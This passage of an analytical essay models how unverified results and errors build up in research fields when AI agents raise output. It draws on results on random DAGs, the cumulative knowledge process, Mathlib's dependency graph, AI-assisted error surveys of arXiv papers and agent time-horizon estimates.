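*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2024) covers both cases with a single function of how many dependents a result already has. If the function is constant, the choice is random, and if it rises with the number of dependents, popular results are more likely to be chosen. But the function ignores age, so it can't represent a preference for recent work, which matters far more for depth.

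### How much of the stock is already in use

The random rule also shows how many unverified results have something resting on them. The ith result escapes use by the next one with probability 1 − 1/i, by the one after that with probability 1 − 1/(i + 1), and so on. Multiplied together, these chances come to about i/n. Burghart (2026), in *Ancestries in random d-DAGs*, proves the general version, in which each new result draws d premises and the chance of remaining unused is about (i/n)^d. With one premise each, summing over the unverified results gives a built-upon stock of about

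n(1 − 1/Λ)²/2.

In the earlier example of a field with 100 results and 80 checks a month, 240 results are unverified after a year, and others have built on about 24 of them. If output rises tenfold while checks stay at 80 a month, 11,040 are unverified and others have built on about 5,080. The number of unverified results that can pass errors on grows more than 200-fold, while the total number unverified grows 46-fold. The first number grows faster because results at a high load stay unverified long enough for others to build on them, whereas at a low load the unverified results are all recent and few people have had time to use them.

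Under this rule, the share of the stock that other results build on never exceeds one half. If each result had two premises, that share could exceed one half, and it would be about 64% in the tenfold field.

### Building on the newest result

Now suppose each new result builds on the newest one available. Programmers do this when they change the current version of a program, and an AI agent does it when it extends what it finished an hour ago. The chain then goes back in steps of one cycle time, c, until it reaches the verified results from before time t/Λ. Its unverified depth is about

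t(1 − 1/Λ)/c.

At a load of 10, the depth after twelve months is about 11 with a monthly cycle and 324 with a daily one, counting thirty days to a month. Both figures double after two years. The depth has no limit because the newest verified result is further in the past each month, and the chain has one step for each cycle since that result.

So it matters how AI multiplies a field's output. Suppose the field with 100 results and 80 checks a month has a monthly cycle. It could reach 1,000 results a month by running ten times as many agents in parallel at the old pace, or by having the same number of agents finish each result in a tenth of the time.

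| After one year | Original field | Ten times as many agents | Cycles ten times shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified stock | 240 | 11,040 | 11,040 |
| Depth, random premises | 0.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Depth, popular premises | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Depth, newest premises | 2.4 | 11 | 110 |

Adding agents and shortening cycles produce the same stock of unverified results, but when researchers build on the newest result, shorter cycles make the chains ten times as deep. Extra agents mostly add more results at each depth. They also raise the depth from 2.4 to 11, because the higher load leaves more of the year's results unverified. They cannot raise it past 12, since a year has only twelve monthly cycles. Shortening the cycle by another factor of ten would raise the depth from 110 to about 1,190.

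The two effects are not always separate. *Understanding Main Path Analysis* (Price and Evans, 2025) includes a model that scatters results at random over a square. One result can build on another only if it is further along in both directions and the two are close together. The longest chain had 60 links with about 1,000 results and averaged 622 with about 100,000, so its length was roughly twice the square root of the number of results. A chain of random choices through 100,000 results would have only about 12 links. Adding results to the same square brings neighbors closer together, so the longest chain can have more, shorter links. Something similar could happen if many agents started building on one another's results within minutes. The cycle time would fall even though no single agent worked faster, and it could keep falling until it reached the time an agent needs to produce one result.

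### Between random and newest

A moderate preference for recent work does not make depth grow without limit. If researchers always choose at random from the newest half of all results, the depth at a load of 10 stays at about seven. The newest half covers a longer period as the field ages, so the steps back in time lengthen too. Depth grows steadily if researchers instead prefer work of a fixed age, such as last month's, however old the field is. For a related model in computer science, usually called random circuits, *Longest path distance in random circuits* (2011) derives laws for the longest chain when each premise lies at a random fraction of the way through the existing results.

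Even then, if each result has one premise, occasional use of older work limits the depth. Suppose nine results in ten build on the newest result and the tenth builds on an earlier one chosen at random. Traced backward, a chain takes about nine short steps between random jumps, and it usually reaches a verified result after three or four jumps. At a load of 10, the depth levels off at about 32, however short the cycle.

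This protection holds only if each result rests on a single premise. Someone who returns to an old theorem will usually apply it to something new, and the result then rests on both. Depth is the length of the longest chain, so the old premise doesn't shorten the chain through the new one. If every result uses at least one premise from the latest cycle, depth grows as fast as it would if all the premises came from that cycle.

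### Slow checks

A field can have deep unverified chains even when it has enough checkers. Suppose the load is below 1 but each check takes a time δ to complete. Everything younger than δ is then unverified, and a chain of newest results has a depth of about

δ/c.

If checking a result takes six months, the chain of unverified results is about 6 deep with a monthly research cycle and 180 deep with a daily one. Hiring more reviewers doesn't shorten the chain unless it makes each review faster.

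If each review takes three days, as Gusev and Bernal Neira assume, an agent that extends its latest result every hour would be 72 results ahead of the last verified one, even if reviewers started on every result immediately. At a load above 1, when results arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the delay keeps growing, and so does the gap.

If results draw their premises at random from the field's earlier results, a delay in verification has little effect. In a ten-year-old field, a six-month delay leaves only the most recent 5% of results unverified, and the expected depth of a chain of unverified results is about 0.05. Slow review is therefore tolerable in a field that works mainly from its older literature, but not in one where agents build on the previous night's results.

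### Checking at random

Few institutions check the oldest results first. A journal reviews new submissions, and a result that misses its review may never get another. Suppose a field picks a random fraction 1/Λ of its results to check as they appear and never goes back to the rest. With random premises, a chain has about ln n ancestors in total, and each is unverified with probability 1 − 1/Λ. The expected number of unverified ancestors is therefore about

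(1 − 1/Λ) ln n.

For 12,000 results at a load of 10, this is about 8.5, compared with 2.3 when the same number of checks is done oldest first. It also keeps growing by about two for every tenfold increase in the number of results, because the early results left unchecked are never checked later.

Results have fewer unverified ancestors on average if checkers draw at random from the whole backlog instead of only from new results, because older results get more chances to be checked. The expected number is then about six for the same 12,000 results, and it eventually levels off at Λ − 1, or nine.

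These comparisons assume local checks. Under oldest-first checking, local and independent checks work equally well, because every step behind a verified result has already passed its own check. When checks are scattered, an independent check is much more valuable than a local one, because it makes a result safe to use regardless of the results it builds on.

In the daily chain of newest results, with a load of 10, local checks leave 324 unverified ancestors after a year of work, whether they run oldest first or at random. But if the field promptly and independently tests a random tenth of its new results, a new result has on average only nine unverified ancestors between it and the nearest tested one. Oldest-first checking is therefore a good policy where people draw on the whole literature, but a poor one where they mostly extend the latest work and independent tests are available.

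### Several premises

Real results usually have more than one premise, so the number of earlier results they rest on, directly or indirectly, grows much faster than the length of any single chain. Janson (2023), in *The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph*, studies the case where each new result has several premises chosen at random from earlier results. With two premises each, the newest of n results rests on about 2.09√n results on average, counting itself. With d premises each, the number grows in proportion to n^((d − 1)/d).

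| Results in the field | One premise each | Two premises each | Three premises each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 5 | about 21 | about 35 |
| 10,000 | about 10 | about 209 | about 750 |
| 1,000,000 | about 14 | about 2,090 | about 16,000 |

Going backward from the newest result, each ancestor has two premises of its own to trace, so the number of open lines keeps rising. At first the lines rarely meet, and Janson shows that they multiply like a population in which each member lives for a random time and then splits in two. By the time they reach the verified results, there are on average 2Λ lines. The count started at two and each ancestor added one, so the expected number of unverified ancestors under oldest-first checking is

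2(Λ − 1).

At a load of 10, that figure is 18, compared with 2.3 when each result has one premise. It is about 150 when each result has three premises and the field is large enough.

The longest chain grows much less. A chain that always follows the more recent of two random premises has an expected unverified depth of 2 ln Λ, or 4.6 at a load of 10. This is a lower bound for the longest chain, since another route may be longer. But Evans and colleagues simulated networks of up to 100 million papers and found that the longest chain also grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. So when premises are random, adding more premises mostly makes the ancestry wider.

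The order of checking also matters more when results have several premises. With two premises per result, 10,000 results and a load of 10, the newest result has about 188 unverified ancestors under random checks on new results, compared with 18 under oldest-first checking.

Burghart's theorems show how much of a field can rest on its early results. In the same field of 10,000 results, nearly everything typically rests on the 10th, and about two-fifths of the field rests on the 100th. Only about 1% rests on the 1,000th, and the 5,000th supports an average of three later results. An uncorrected error in one of the earliest results could therefore affect most of the field, while a typical recent error affects almost none of it.

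Burghart also finds that two consecutive new results share just over half of their ancestry, about 113 of 209 results in this field. If each result had only one premise, they would share only two ancestors on average. So two new results that agree may look like independent support for each other when they mostly rest on the same earlier results. Almost all of the shared ancestors are old, so checking the oldest results first would verify them, while checking at random would leave most of them unverified.

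Actual premises are not chosen independently of one another. A theorem about prime numbers will probably use other theorems about prime numbers. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues limited their model to one premise partly to avoid having to decide which premises are relevant to one another. Ancestries can still be large when premises cluster, even though related premises share ancestors. In an example from Price and Evans's model, where every premise is a near neighbor and each result has many premises, the final result rested on more than nine-tenths of the roughly 1,000 others.

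### Dependencies in a real library

The best measurements of how results depend on one another come from Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics written for the proof assistant Lean. Lean records every premise that a proof uses, so researchers don't have to infer dependencies from citations. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the library as of February 2026, when it contained 308,129 declarations, mostly theorems and definitions, with a median of 19 premises each. The longest chain of dependencies has 84 declarations.

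The library is far shallower than one in which each declaration builds on the one before, which would have hundreds of thousands of layers. It is also shallower than it would be if premises were chosen at random. If each declaration had 19 random premises, the chain from a new declaration through the most recent premise at each step would average about 190 links. Lean's compiler inserts about three-quarters of the dependencies automatically, and many of these concern the workings of the language more than the mathematics. But even with only the remaining seven or so premises per declaration, random choice would give an average chain of nearly 80 links, about as long as the longest in the library.

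Mathlib looks more like a library that grew by reusing popular results. Half of its declarations have at most one direct dependent, while the most heavily used has 89,936. In all, 38.8% have no dependents in the library, compared with about 5% if each declaration used 19 premises chosen at random. Some of these unused declarations are copies that Lean generates, such as additive versions of theorems about multiplication, so the figure exaggerates how much mathematics goes unused. Smaller projects depend on the same core. *TheoremGraph* (2026), which maps 25 Lean libraries, reports that most dependencies of the research projects among them are on Mathlib.

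The measured depth depends on what one counts. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) found chains of up to about 300 steps in a version from October 2025. They included about 464,000 elements, many more than Li and colleagues, which probably explains part of the difference. They also measured how long each element would be if every reference were replaced with its full content, down to Lean's most basic terms. This length roughly doubles with each layer and reaches about 10^104 terms, while definitions and proofs as people write them stay about the same length at every depth. Checking one element on its own therefore stays manageable at any depth, but nobody could check a deep result by reading everything beneath it.

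Coarser records can exaggerate how much one piece of work relies on another. A Mathlib file that imports another gains access to everything in it, but Li and colleagues found that the typical file uses only 1.6% of what it imports. The graph of files is 153 steps deep, nearly twice as deep as the graph of declarations. Similarly, Evans and colleagues cite evidence that authors may not have directly used about 70% of the papers in a typical bibliography. Citations can also hide how knowledge reached an author. Evans and colleagues cite a 1965 paper, but say that most of what they took from it came through later work, some of which they don't cite.

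Mathlib's structure is reassuring about mature mathematics, but less so about fast research. Its maintainers reorganize it continually, so its layers reflect logical structure more than the order of discovery. The compiler has also checked every proof, so the library shows how results connect but not how people behave when their premises are unverified. Evans and colleagues note that real authors prefer to cite recent papers, a preference their own model leaves out.

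AI agents may favor the newest results even more, especially when they work alone for long stretches and their own latest output is the easiest thing to extend. An agent that builds on its previous result every hour produces a chain about a dozen results deep overnight. If premises were instead chosen at random, with a load of 10, even the deepest of 12,000 results would have only about nine unverified ancestors.

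## Whether checking removes errors that later results have inherited

Long chains do less harm if researchers look back along them, find the errors and retract whatever inherited them. The *cumulative knowledge process* of Ben-Eliezer and colleagues models this correction mathematically as new results accumulate. In the model, enough checking eventually removes every error. But the proof requires about five checks for each new result, and a field with a fixed checking capacity falls further short of that as its output rises.

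### How the process works

The process adds one result at a time and repeats four steps.

1. Researchers choose one earlier result to build on. Their chance of choosing a given result is proportional to one plus the number of results already built on it, and they never choose a retracted one.
2. With probability ε, the per-step error rate, they make a mistake in the new step. Nobody can see the mistake without a check.
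3. With probability p, they run a check. It covers the new result and its ancestors up to k steps back, which makes k + 1 results in all. Call k the *reach* of the check.
4. The check stops at the first error or already retracted result it meets. The researchers then retract everything on the path from there to the new result.

In the small run below, checks have a reach of two.

| New result | Builds on | Own step | Check | Newly retracted |
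|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | sound | none | none |
| B | A | wrong | none | none |
| C | B | sound | none | none |
| D | C | sound | none | none |
| E | B | sound | none | none |
| F | D | sound | F, D and C pass | none |
| G | C | sound | G and C pass, B fails | B, C, G |
| H | D | sound | H and D pass, C is already retracted | D, H |

F passed its check even though it rested on B, because B was three steps back. At the end, A, E and F were still in use, and two of the three were false. The researchers found the error in B, but E and F remained in use because neither was on a path that led to a retraction.

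Brandenberger and colleagues, who extended the model, argue that this limited form of retraction is realistic. Someone who finds an error may tell the person who made it and those who wrote the few papers they read while tracing it. They seldom have the time or means to reach everyone else whose work depends on the error, and no central agency does it for them.

### When a single error dies out

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first study a simple model that starts from one false result and adds no new errors. Every later result inherits the original error, which dies out if researchers eventually retract everything.

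| Chance of a check (p) | Reach (k) | What happens to the error |
|---|---|---|
| at least 6/7 | 5 or more | it dies out with certainty |
| above 1/4, below 6/7 | 5 or more | unknown |
| above 1/4, below 1 | 3 or 4 | unknown |
| above 0, at most 1/4 | 2 or more | it can survive forever |
| below 1 | 2 | it can survive forever |

The figure of 6/7 comes from a scoring argument. Retractions break the tree into fragments, and the proof gives each fragment a score in which results far from the fragment's top count heavily. Let D be the fragment's total attachment weight, which is the sum over its results of one plus the number of dependents. A new result that triggers no retraction raises the score by a fraction 3/D on average. In a large fragment, a new result lands close enough to the top for a check to reach the retracted result above it with a chance of at least (2k − 3)/D, and such a check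 at least halves the score. The score therefore shrinks on average if

p(2k − 3) ≥ 6.

At a reach of five, this means p ≥ 6/7. Earlier statements of the theorem allowed a reach of four, which is too short. The top result of a fragment can look sound, and the check then needs one more step to get to the retracted result above it.

Survival at low p follows from a different count, the number of fragments plus the number of results that nothing depends on yet. Each new result raises this count by more than 1/2 − 2p on average, so when p is below 1/4, the count tends to grow and has a positive chance of never returning to zero.

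A reach of two also fails. Suppose researchers have retracted a false result, but the one result built directly on it, r, is still in use. A check with a reach of two can find the retracted premise only if someone builds directly on r. As the tree below r grows, each new result is less likely to do so, and the average wait for one that does is infinite. By the time someone finds the problem, the tree may be so large that retracting one path leaves many separate fragments, each of which can start the same process again.

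"Can survive forever" means only that the probability is above zero. In the simple model, the first new result has to build on the false one, so a check removes the error immediately with probability p. With a reach of two and p at 99%, at least 99% of such errors are removed after one more result. The theorem is about the rare errors that remain, which matter because a field that keeps making errors has many chances to produce one that survives.

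Nobody seems to have found the exact threshold between 1/4 and 6/7. Brandenberger and colleagues proved that if an error dies out at some p and k in the simple model, it also dies out at any higher p or k. Each reach therefore has at most one threshold, with survival below it and elimination above. They also simulated the process for 2,000 steps, 20 times for each combination of p and k, and saw what looks like a sharp transition. But an error that lasts 2,000 steps may die later, and a survival rate of 1% would usually not show up in 20 runs.

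Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for rarer checks with a longer reach. If p is at least 12/(2k − 3), the largest false fragment among n results almost always stays below a constant times n^0.55, a share of the total that shrinks toward zero as n grows. This limits each fragment separately, so many small fragments could still add up to a large number of false results. The constant is also so large that with p at 1/6, which requires a reach of at least 38, the bound is uninformative until the field has about 10^17 results.

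### When researchers keep making errors

In the general model, every new step can be wrong. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that for any ε below 1, a high enough p and k still eliminate the effects of every error. Their condition is explicit, and for a reach of five or more it simplifies to

p > (6 − 2ε)/(7 − 3ε).

The required p barely depends on the error rate, rising from 86% when one step in twenty is wrong to 91% when half are.

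Individual errors still appear all the time, so the useful question is how many false results are in circulation at once. Under the same condition, the expected number of undetected false results is at most

ε(1 − p)/(1 − ε)

times the expected number of true ones. With ε at 5% and p at 87%, this is about seven false results for every thousand true ones. If nobody checked anything, the same growth rule would make about 23% of the first 12,000 results false.

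The bound has the same order as ε(1 − p), the rate at which new errors get past the check on the result that introduces them. So heavy checking removes inherited errors about as fast as they spread, and the errors that remain are mostly recent and have few dependents. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues show that further analysis could improve the bound by at most a constant factor, because some errors will always be too new for anyone to have built on them.

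With too little checking, errors can survive forever. Brandenberger and colleagues prove this for any p below ε, however far back each check looks. The reason is that falsehood tends to gain entry points in the tree below an error. An entry point is either an error itself or a result that rests directly on a retracted one. A new result adds an entry point if it is wrong and nobody checks it, which has probability ε(1 − p). It removes at most one if it is sound and someone checks it, which has probability (1 − ε)p. The difference is ε − p, so the number of entry points tends to grow when p is below ε.

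For small error rates this is a weak condition. A more detailed bound in the same paper shows that with one premise per result and ε at 5%, errors can survive at any p below about 26%. Making fewer mistakes per step therefore does little to reduce the checking the model requires, although it leaves fewer mistakes to find.

### Several premises, adversaries and imperfect checks

Brandenberger and colleagues let each result have several premises. They also allow any attachment rule in which an extra dependent never makes a result less likely to be chosen and adds at most a fixed amount to its weight. Errors still die out in all these cases if p and k are high enough.

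When a result has several premises, a check has more routes back to an error, so it can succeed with a shorter reach. But it also involves reading more results. The table applies their condition for a single initial error to a field where researchers prefer to build on popular results and check back through each premise with probability p. The last column is an upper limit because it is calculated as if all the ancestors were different.

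| Premises per result | Reach | Required p | Results checked per new result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 86% | 4.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 79% | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 18.5 |
| 19 | 2 | 63% | about 240 |

Results with one premise need a reach of only four here because these checks also detect whether the last result they read has a retracted premise. The median number of premises in Mathlib, the library of computer-checked mathematics, is nineteen. The theorem extends to realistic numbers of premises, but its guarantee then requires a lot of reading. In simulations, errors died out over a wider range of p and k as the number of premises rose, but those simulations fixed the reach and did not count how much the checks read.

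Brandenberger and colleagues model malicious contributors as an adversary who adds a small share of the results and chooses each one's premises and whether it is true. Errors still die out if that share is low enough. With one premise per result, ε at 5% and p at 90%, their condition for this holds as long as the adversary contributes no more than about 4% of all results.

Checking fails altogether when popularity effects are very strong. If a result's attractiveness grows at least as fast as the cube of its number of dependents, one result can attract all later work. When that result is false and the error lies further back than the checks reach, nobody ever finds it. Few fields are this concentrated, but one in which every agent uses the same software package comes close.

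The extension to imperfect checks is the most demanding in practice. If reading a wrong step reveals the mistake only with probability s, then p × s, rather than p alone, must reach the threshold for the guarantee to hold. The reviewers in the controlled trials mentioned earlier caught at most a third of the planted errors. At that rate, p × s cannot exceed one third even if every new result triggers a check, far below the required 6/7. Five independent reviewers who each catch a third of the errors would together catch 87%, which is just enough. With a reach of five, this requires 30 readings for every new result.

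Even this assumes that each reviewer has an independent chance of seeing the mistake. If one error in ten is of a kind that no reviewer can recognize, those errors will remain however many times the work is checked.

### What a fixed checking capacity allows

The theorems specify how often researchers should check, while a real field has a limited number of checks to spend. A check with reach k covers up to k + 1 results, so checking after a share p of new results costs up to p(k + 1) single-result checks per new result. A field with load Λ has 1/Λ checks available for each new result. The highest p it can sustain is therefore

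p = 1/(Λ(k + 1)),

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. When output rises and capacity stays fixed, p falls in proportion.

Meeting the sufficient condition of p = 6/7 and k = 5 takes up to 36/7, or about 5.1, checks per new result. The earlier example field, with 100 new results and 80 checks a month, would need up to 514 checks a month. The table shows how much checking this and other fields could do at a reach of five, and what the simple model then predicts.

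| Load | Highest affordable p | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 86% | errors die out |
| 0.5 | 33% | unknown |
| 1.25 (original field) | 13% | errors can survive |
| 12.5 (ten times the output) | 1.3% | errors can survive |

The original field already failed this standard before AI multiplied its output. At ten times the output, p is also below ε for any error rate above 1.3%.

Dividing the same effort differently would not remove the inherited errors in either field. In the simple model, errors survive at any reach up to two, so removing them requires a reach of at least three, as well as p above 1/4. Meeting both conditions takes more than one check per new result if every check covers its full length. A field with a load of 1 or more cannot do that much checking, however it balances frequent checks against long ones.

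A longer reach also can't make up for rare checks. With p at 1/4 and a reach of 20, the process takes 5.25 checks per new result, slightly more than the 5.1 that can guarantee elimination, yet errors can survive. The weaker guarantee about the size of false fragments doesn't save effort either, since its condition always requires at least six checks per new result.

### Where the model is too strict or too lenient

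The process keeps no record of which results have passed a check. If a thousand results build on the same theorem, researchers may check that theorem hundreds of times, and the model counts each check separately. With perfect checks and a public record of what has passed, one check per result would be enough to verify everything. A field with a load of 1 could then keep its whole literature free of errors, whereas the model predicts that errors can survive there. The figure of 5.1 is therefore at least partly due to the lack of such a record. Repeating checks is less wasteful when they are imperfect, because a later check can catch an error that an earlier one missed.

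The thresholds also show only what the proof can establish, and the behavior may change elsewhere. For example, when a fragment consists of a single result, a successful check removes it entirely, but the proof only counts the check as halving the score. The true threshold could therefore be well below 6/7, and checking may also remove the errors in some of the cases listed as "unknown" in the table above.

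Limited retraction also makes the model pessimistic. In the simple model, the chance that the nth result builds directly on the original error is at least about 1/(2n), and the sum of these chances grows without limit as the field grows. If finding an error automatically retracted every result that depended on it, any p above zero would therefore eventually catch the error, even with a reach of one, though this could take a long time. OpenAI's October release came close to automatic retraction because one organization held all the manuscripts and could withdraw the two dependent ones along with the faulty one. Most research has no single organization that can do this.

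Other assumptions make checking look more effective in the model than it would be in practice. The model treats errors as independent, but one faulty tool or confused agent can introduce the same mistake in dozens of places, and researchers would then have to find each copy separately. The model also assumes that each check finishes before the next result appears, so it leaves out the chains of unverified results that build up during slow checks.

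The most serious problem with applying the model to AI research is that it doesn't make new results more likely to build on recent ones, a gap that Brandenberger and colleagues list among their open problems. Under the original attachment rule, a field of 12,000 results has chains averaging about five steps, so a check that goes back five steps often covers most of a result's history. An agent that always extends its newest result produces a chain hundreds of steps long, and a check that starts from the newest result covers only the last few.

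In such a chain, an error has k + 1 chances of being caught, one when it appears and one with each of the next k results. It escapes them all with probability

(1 − p)^(k + 1).

After that, no check from the newest result reaches back far enough, and everything that follows inherits the error. At p = 6/7 and a reach of five, only about one error in 118,000 escapes. If one step in twenty is wrong, one error becomes permanent per 2.4 million results, which is tolerable. But at the 13% that the original field could manage, 42% of errors escape, and at 1.3%, 92% do. With any fixed reach, an error eventually escapes unless p is exactly 1, so this rule no longer guarantees that errors are eliminated, though heavy checking still works well for a long time.

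### A constant share of effort

Brandenberger and colleagues show that spending a constant share of effort on checking can keep a constant share of knowledge valid, even when a constant share of new steps is wrong. This is a reason for optimism, because the number of earlier results behind each new one keeps growing, and the work of checking could have grown faster than output. Their theorems show that nobody has to trace a result back to the beginning of the field, because later researchers search the recent steps again and errors seldom spread far.

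The share of research effort spent on checking depends on how much work each check takes. At 5.1 checks per new result, checking uses about a third of all research effort if a check takes a tenth of the work of producing a result, and 84% if it takes the same amount of work.

The same theorems also support a more pessimistic reading, because checking a constant share of results requires more checks as output grows. When the example field raises its output from 100 results a month to 1,000, the required number of checks rises from 514 to 5,143. Human reviewers could not expand that fast. In the model, the people who produce results also do the checking, so capacity grows with output. AI agents could in principle work the same way by spending part of their time checking what they build on. The optimistic reading then depends on whether agents can check well enough and whether their operators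 are willing to provide the computing time.

Some goals need more than a constant share. The cumulative knowledge process keeps most results true, but a user of one long argument needs every step in it to be right. Liu and colleagues analyze an AI system that checks each step, retries any step that fails, and builds on the first version that passes. To guarantee that all N steps are correct with probability 1 − δ, the error rate among steps that *pass* the check must be below

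1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N).

A 95% guarantee that the whole chain is correct requires an error rate per step of about one in 2,000 for a hundred steps and one in 20,000 for a thousand. Extra retries don't help, because they make it more likely that some result passes the check but don't make a passing result more reliable.

The system therefore needs stricter checks as chains lengthen, and the amount of work this takes depends on how it makes them stricter. Liu and colleagues consider repeating independent checks on each step. If every check has to approve, the checks reject sound steps so often that the total work grows as the chain's length raised to a power greater than one. If a majority is enough, and the checks separate good steps from bad ones reliably enough, the work per step grows only with the logarithm of the length. Going from a hundred steps to ten thousand would then roughly double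 the checking per step. These guarantees cover the worst case, in which nobody ever repairs an error that has passed, so a system that also rechecks earlier steps might need less work.

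## Whether lower error rates offset deeper chains

Few fields can do the checking that these theorems require, so most will keep building on unchecked results. Those fields can still do well if AI agents make few enough mistakes to offset the longer chains they produce.

### The break-even rule

When a result needs D unverified steps to be right, counting its own, the chain formula (1 − ε)^D is close to

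e^(−εD)

for small error rates. The exponent εD is the expected number of errors in the chain, and reliability stays the same as long as this number does. If chains become ten times as deep, the error rate has to fall at least tenfold to make up for it.

Suppose researchers get 10% of their steps wrong and a typical result depends on three unverified steps. All three are right 73% of the time. If AI agents cut the error rate to 2% but produce chains of 30 steps, all the steps are right only 55% of the time. At that error rate, chains longer than about 16 steps are less reliable than the original three-step chain.

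*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many steps a system can complete with an even chance of making no mistakes. The answer is about 0.69/ε, where ε is the error rate per step, which gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore allows a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success, so progress that looks small on short tests can matter a great deal for long work.

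How far the error rate must fall to offset deeper chains depends on how the field expands. In the earlier example field, which produces 100 results a month and checks 80, a new result that builds on the newest available one has about 2.4 unverified ancestors after a year. With a 5% error rate, the whole chain is correct 84% of the time. If the field runs ten times as many agents, the new result has 11 unverified ancestors, and the error rate must fall to 1.4% to keep reliability at 84%. If the field shortens its cycles tenfold instead, the result has 110, and the error rate must fall to about 0.16%.

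### When results build on random premises

Lower error rates offset a higher load much more easily if each new result builds on one random earlier result and checkers take the oldest results first. The chain passes through the kth result with probability 1/k, so each unverified result contributes a factor of 1 − ε/k. Multiplying these factors, and including the new result's own step, gives a reliability of about

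(1 − ε)Λ^(−ε).

With an error rate of 10% and a load of 10, reliability is 71%. A tenfold rise in output with no extra checking increases the load to 100, but reliability still rises to 89% if the error rate falls to 2%. An error rate of 6% would be enough to keep reliability at 71%.

This comfortable margin disappears when each result needs two random premises. The number of unverified ancestors then averages 2(Λ − 1), so it grows in proportion to the load instead of its logarithm. Janson's comparison with a splitting population also gives the spread around that average, and with it the chance that every ancestor is right. In a large field, reliability is about

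(1 − ε) / (1 + ε(Λ − 1))².

The table compares a 10% error rate before the expansion with a 2% rate after it. Chains grow from 3 steps to 30 in the first row, and the load rises from 10 to 100 in the other two.

| What new results build on | Reliability before | Reliability after | Error rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| the newest result | 73% | 55% | about 1% |
| one random result | 71% | 89% | about 6% |
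| two random results, both necessary | 25% | 11% | about 1% |

A fivefold improvement is more than enough in the second row but not enough in the other two. Most real results have several premises, so the concern raised by the third row outweighs the reassurance from the second. But the third row also assumes that every ancestor has to be right.

### More false results, but a smaller share

Even when the offset succeeds, the number of false results can rise. If the field in the second row produces 100 results a month before the expansion and 1,000 afterward, with 10 checks a month throughout, the false share of new results falls from 29% to 11%, but the number of new false results rises from about 29 a month to about 106. A result counts as false here if any step behind it is wrong. The number of false results rises whenever output grows by a larger factor than the false share shrinks.

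Someone who needs a single result is better off, and the field gains about 890 sound results a month, up from 71. People who try to correct the literature are worse off, because their ten checks a month now cover 1% of the output instead of 10%.

### Errors in published mathematics

Researchers seldom measure ε directly. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes one of the closest attempts in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Prompts. He and colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, had OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from arXiv papers and search for explicit counterexamples. Each counterexample was then checked and rated for severity.

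| Finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| no counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| edge case: the intent is clear but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| minor: an error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The rate of major errors fell by a factor of four, to 1.46%, but that is only two of 137 papers. At the earlier rate, about eight would be expected, and two or fewer would occur only about 1% of the time. The fall is therefore probably real, but its size is very uncertain because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 5%. Counting major and minor errors together gives a steadier comparison because there are more of them. The share of papers with either kind fell from 36% to 18%, which would offset a doubling of chain depth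 but not a tenfold increase.

These figures are not quite per-step error rates. A paper can contain several theorems and many lemmas, and a theorem may be false because of an error in cited work. The search for counterexamples also misses faulty proofs of true theorems. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, gives an example from a paper he had cowritten. ChatGPT found that the proof of one theorem misdescribed part of the structure it dealt with, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. Anyone who reused the faulty step would have repeated the mistake.

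Gehrunger thinks the rate most likely fell because some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. He adds that part of the fall may come from AI-generated arguments, in which a model may have more trouble finding errors. More than a quarter of arXiv papers from the later period acknowledged using AI. The first explanation would mean that papers had improved, but the second would mean that some errors had become harder to detect with this method.

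### What time horizons imply about errors

Tests of AI agents offer a second way to estimate error rates. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers, and find that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

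Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to turn a horizon into a failure rate. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work that a human would need, however far it has come. The horizon is then a half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Under this *constant-hazard* model, success on a task of length t is

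2^(−t/H),

where H is the 50% horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, an agent fails about 2.5% of tasks that take a person one hour.

If every failure became an undetected error, a chain would have an even chance of being free of errors when its unverified work added up to 27 human hours, whether in 27 small results or three large ones. To keep those odds, the unverified work behind a result can grow only as fast as the horizon, which is the break-even rule in a different unit. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, enough to offset chains ten times as deep.

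The estimate for short tasks is uncertain, however. In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible Weibull curve to METR's data. Hamilton's fits suggested that the failure rate falls as a task continues, with a shape parameter k of about 0.6 for AI agents, where 1 would mean a constant rate. For the same 50% horizon, a falling failure rate implies lower reliability on short tasks than a constant rate does.

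| Success required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 4.1 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

On the second curve, an agent fails about 9% of one-hour tasks, nearly four times as many as under a constant hazard. Small results with low error rates matter most for long chains, but the data are least informative about them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the answer.

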